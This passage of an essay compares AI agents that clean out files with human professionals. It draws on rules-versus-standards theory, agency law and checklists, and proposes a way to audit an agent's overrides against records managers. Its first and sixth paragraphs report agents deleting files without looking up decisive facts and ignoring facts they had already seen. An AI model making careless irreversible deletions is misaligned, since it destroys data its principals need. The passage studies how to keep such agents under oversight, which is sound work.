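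The weakest assumption for AI agents is that the agent knows *x*. If its estimate also contains random error with a standard deviation of *σ*, the loss under full freedom is *b*² + *σ*². At a bias of 0.2, full freedom becomes worse than a fixed amount once *σ* exceeds about 0.21. The controlled tests suggest that ignorance is often a larger problem than bias, because agents acted without looking up the decisive fact. A cap limits the damage an ignorant agent can do but doesn't make it better informed. Designers also have to know which way the agent is biased, because a cap doesn't help if the agent frees too little. In that case, they would need to set a minimum instead.

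The squared error also treats freeing too much and freeing too little as equally bad. If the deletions are permanent, the designers should set the cap lower than this calculation implies.

### Rules, standards and the law of agency

Lawyers drafting a law face the same choice as an AI agent's designers. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides that afterwards.

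Kaplow argues that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often a situation comes up. If designers need 20 hours to write and test a backup rule that saves 10 seconds of deliberation per file, the time saved equals the time spent after 7,200 deletions. A popular agent could reach that number in a day. The question of whether an old lease still matters to a particular tenant comes up rarely and in many forms, so a standard suits it better. Kaplow adds that lawmakers can make a rule more detailed when the extra detail is worth the effort.

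Language models reduce both the work of drafting a rule and the work of applying a standard. A court can correct a driver who misjudges a standard, and other drivers can learn from the ruling, but often nobody tells an agent that it has misjudged one.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, relies mainly on a standard. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, calls the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". A human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. In other respects, they must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and anyone who claims special skill must meet a higher standard. Human agents must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that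 matter to the job. This includes facts they should have known but didn't.

Suppose a company hires a records clerk to throw out old documents. The law doesn't list what the clerk must check first. But if careful clerks normally find out whether a document is part of a lawsuit, a clerk who shreds one without asking has probably breached the duty of care. If the clerk learns that a lease is still in force, the clerk should tell the company. And if the company has told the clerk to check for copies first, the clerk must do so, even if it seems pointless. The clerk therefore works with both fixed instructions and discretion, and professional custom fills the gaps. AI agents don't yet have a settled custom of this kind.

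Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to do both in software. They advise against applying the law to AI agents directly. Agency law disciplines people through incentives and penalties, whereas Desai and Riedl would rely partly on the interfaces through which an AI agent reaches other systems, since a company can design an interface that doesn't offer a forbidden action. They also find that computer science's theory of agents lacks the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first, and they want developers to train models to follow it.

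### How agents differ from professionals

AI agents most resemble human professionals in their lapses. Agents ignore facts they have already seen, much as surgical teams skip steps they know well. In both cases, a timely reminder can help more than further instruction. People who approve an agent's requests without reading them are also behaving much like a team that ticks off a checklist it hasn't gone through.

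The comparison between human experts and AI agents is weaker for how errors spread. Suppose 1,000 offices each employ a records clerk, and one clerk in a hundred wrongly believes that a synchronised copy is a backup. About ten offices are at risk. If all the offices use the same model and it makes this mistake, all 1,000 are at risk. A fixed rule containing the same mistake would be just as harmful, so the spread of errors alone is not a reason to prefer rules. But people can read a rule before it runs and correct it in one place, whereas they usually discover a model's mistaken belief only from what the model does.

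Part of the case for checklists is that people get bored by the 400th document or hurry because the next patient is waiting. Agents don't, so that part doesn't apply to them. Checklists also help get a nurse to speak up to a surgeon, but this benefit applies to agents only if another agent or a person is there to object. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute, because it may well have the same blind spots.

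The largest difference is in training. Surgeons operate under supervision for years and see how their patients recover. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people develop trustworthy intuition only where the environment is regular enough to learn and feedback is prompt. Agents often get prompt feedback when they write code but seldom when they delete documents, so Anthropic's comparison is more convincing for programming than for clearing out a shared drive.

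### Putting the comparison to the test

A company could test whether an agent deserves a professional's discretion by recording where the agent disagrees with a fixed rule. Software would apply the rule to each file, and the agent would separately decide whether to keep or delete it, citing the fact behind its decision. Experienced records managers would judge the same files without seeing the agent's answers. The company would keep every file recoverable for two years and record which ones somebody needed.

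The numbers required are manageable, even for decisions to delete protected files, where the agent has to be right most often. If none of 149 independent decisions of this kind included a needed file, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50 such decisions are mistakes.

The records managers' results would test the comparison. If the agent's overrides turned out as well as theirs, the company could reasonably give it the same discretion for this kind of work. If its overrides turned out like the hiring managers', the company should keep the rule in force and let the agent flag files for a person to review.
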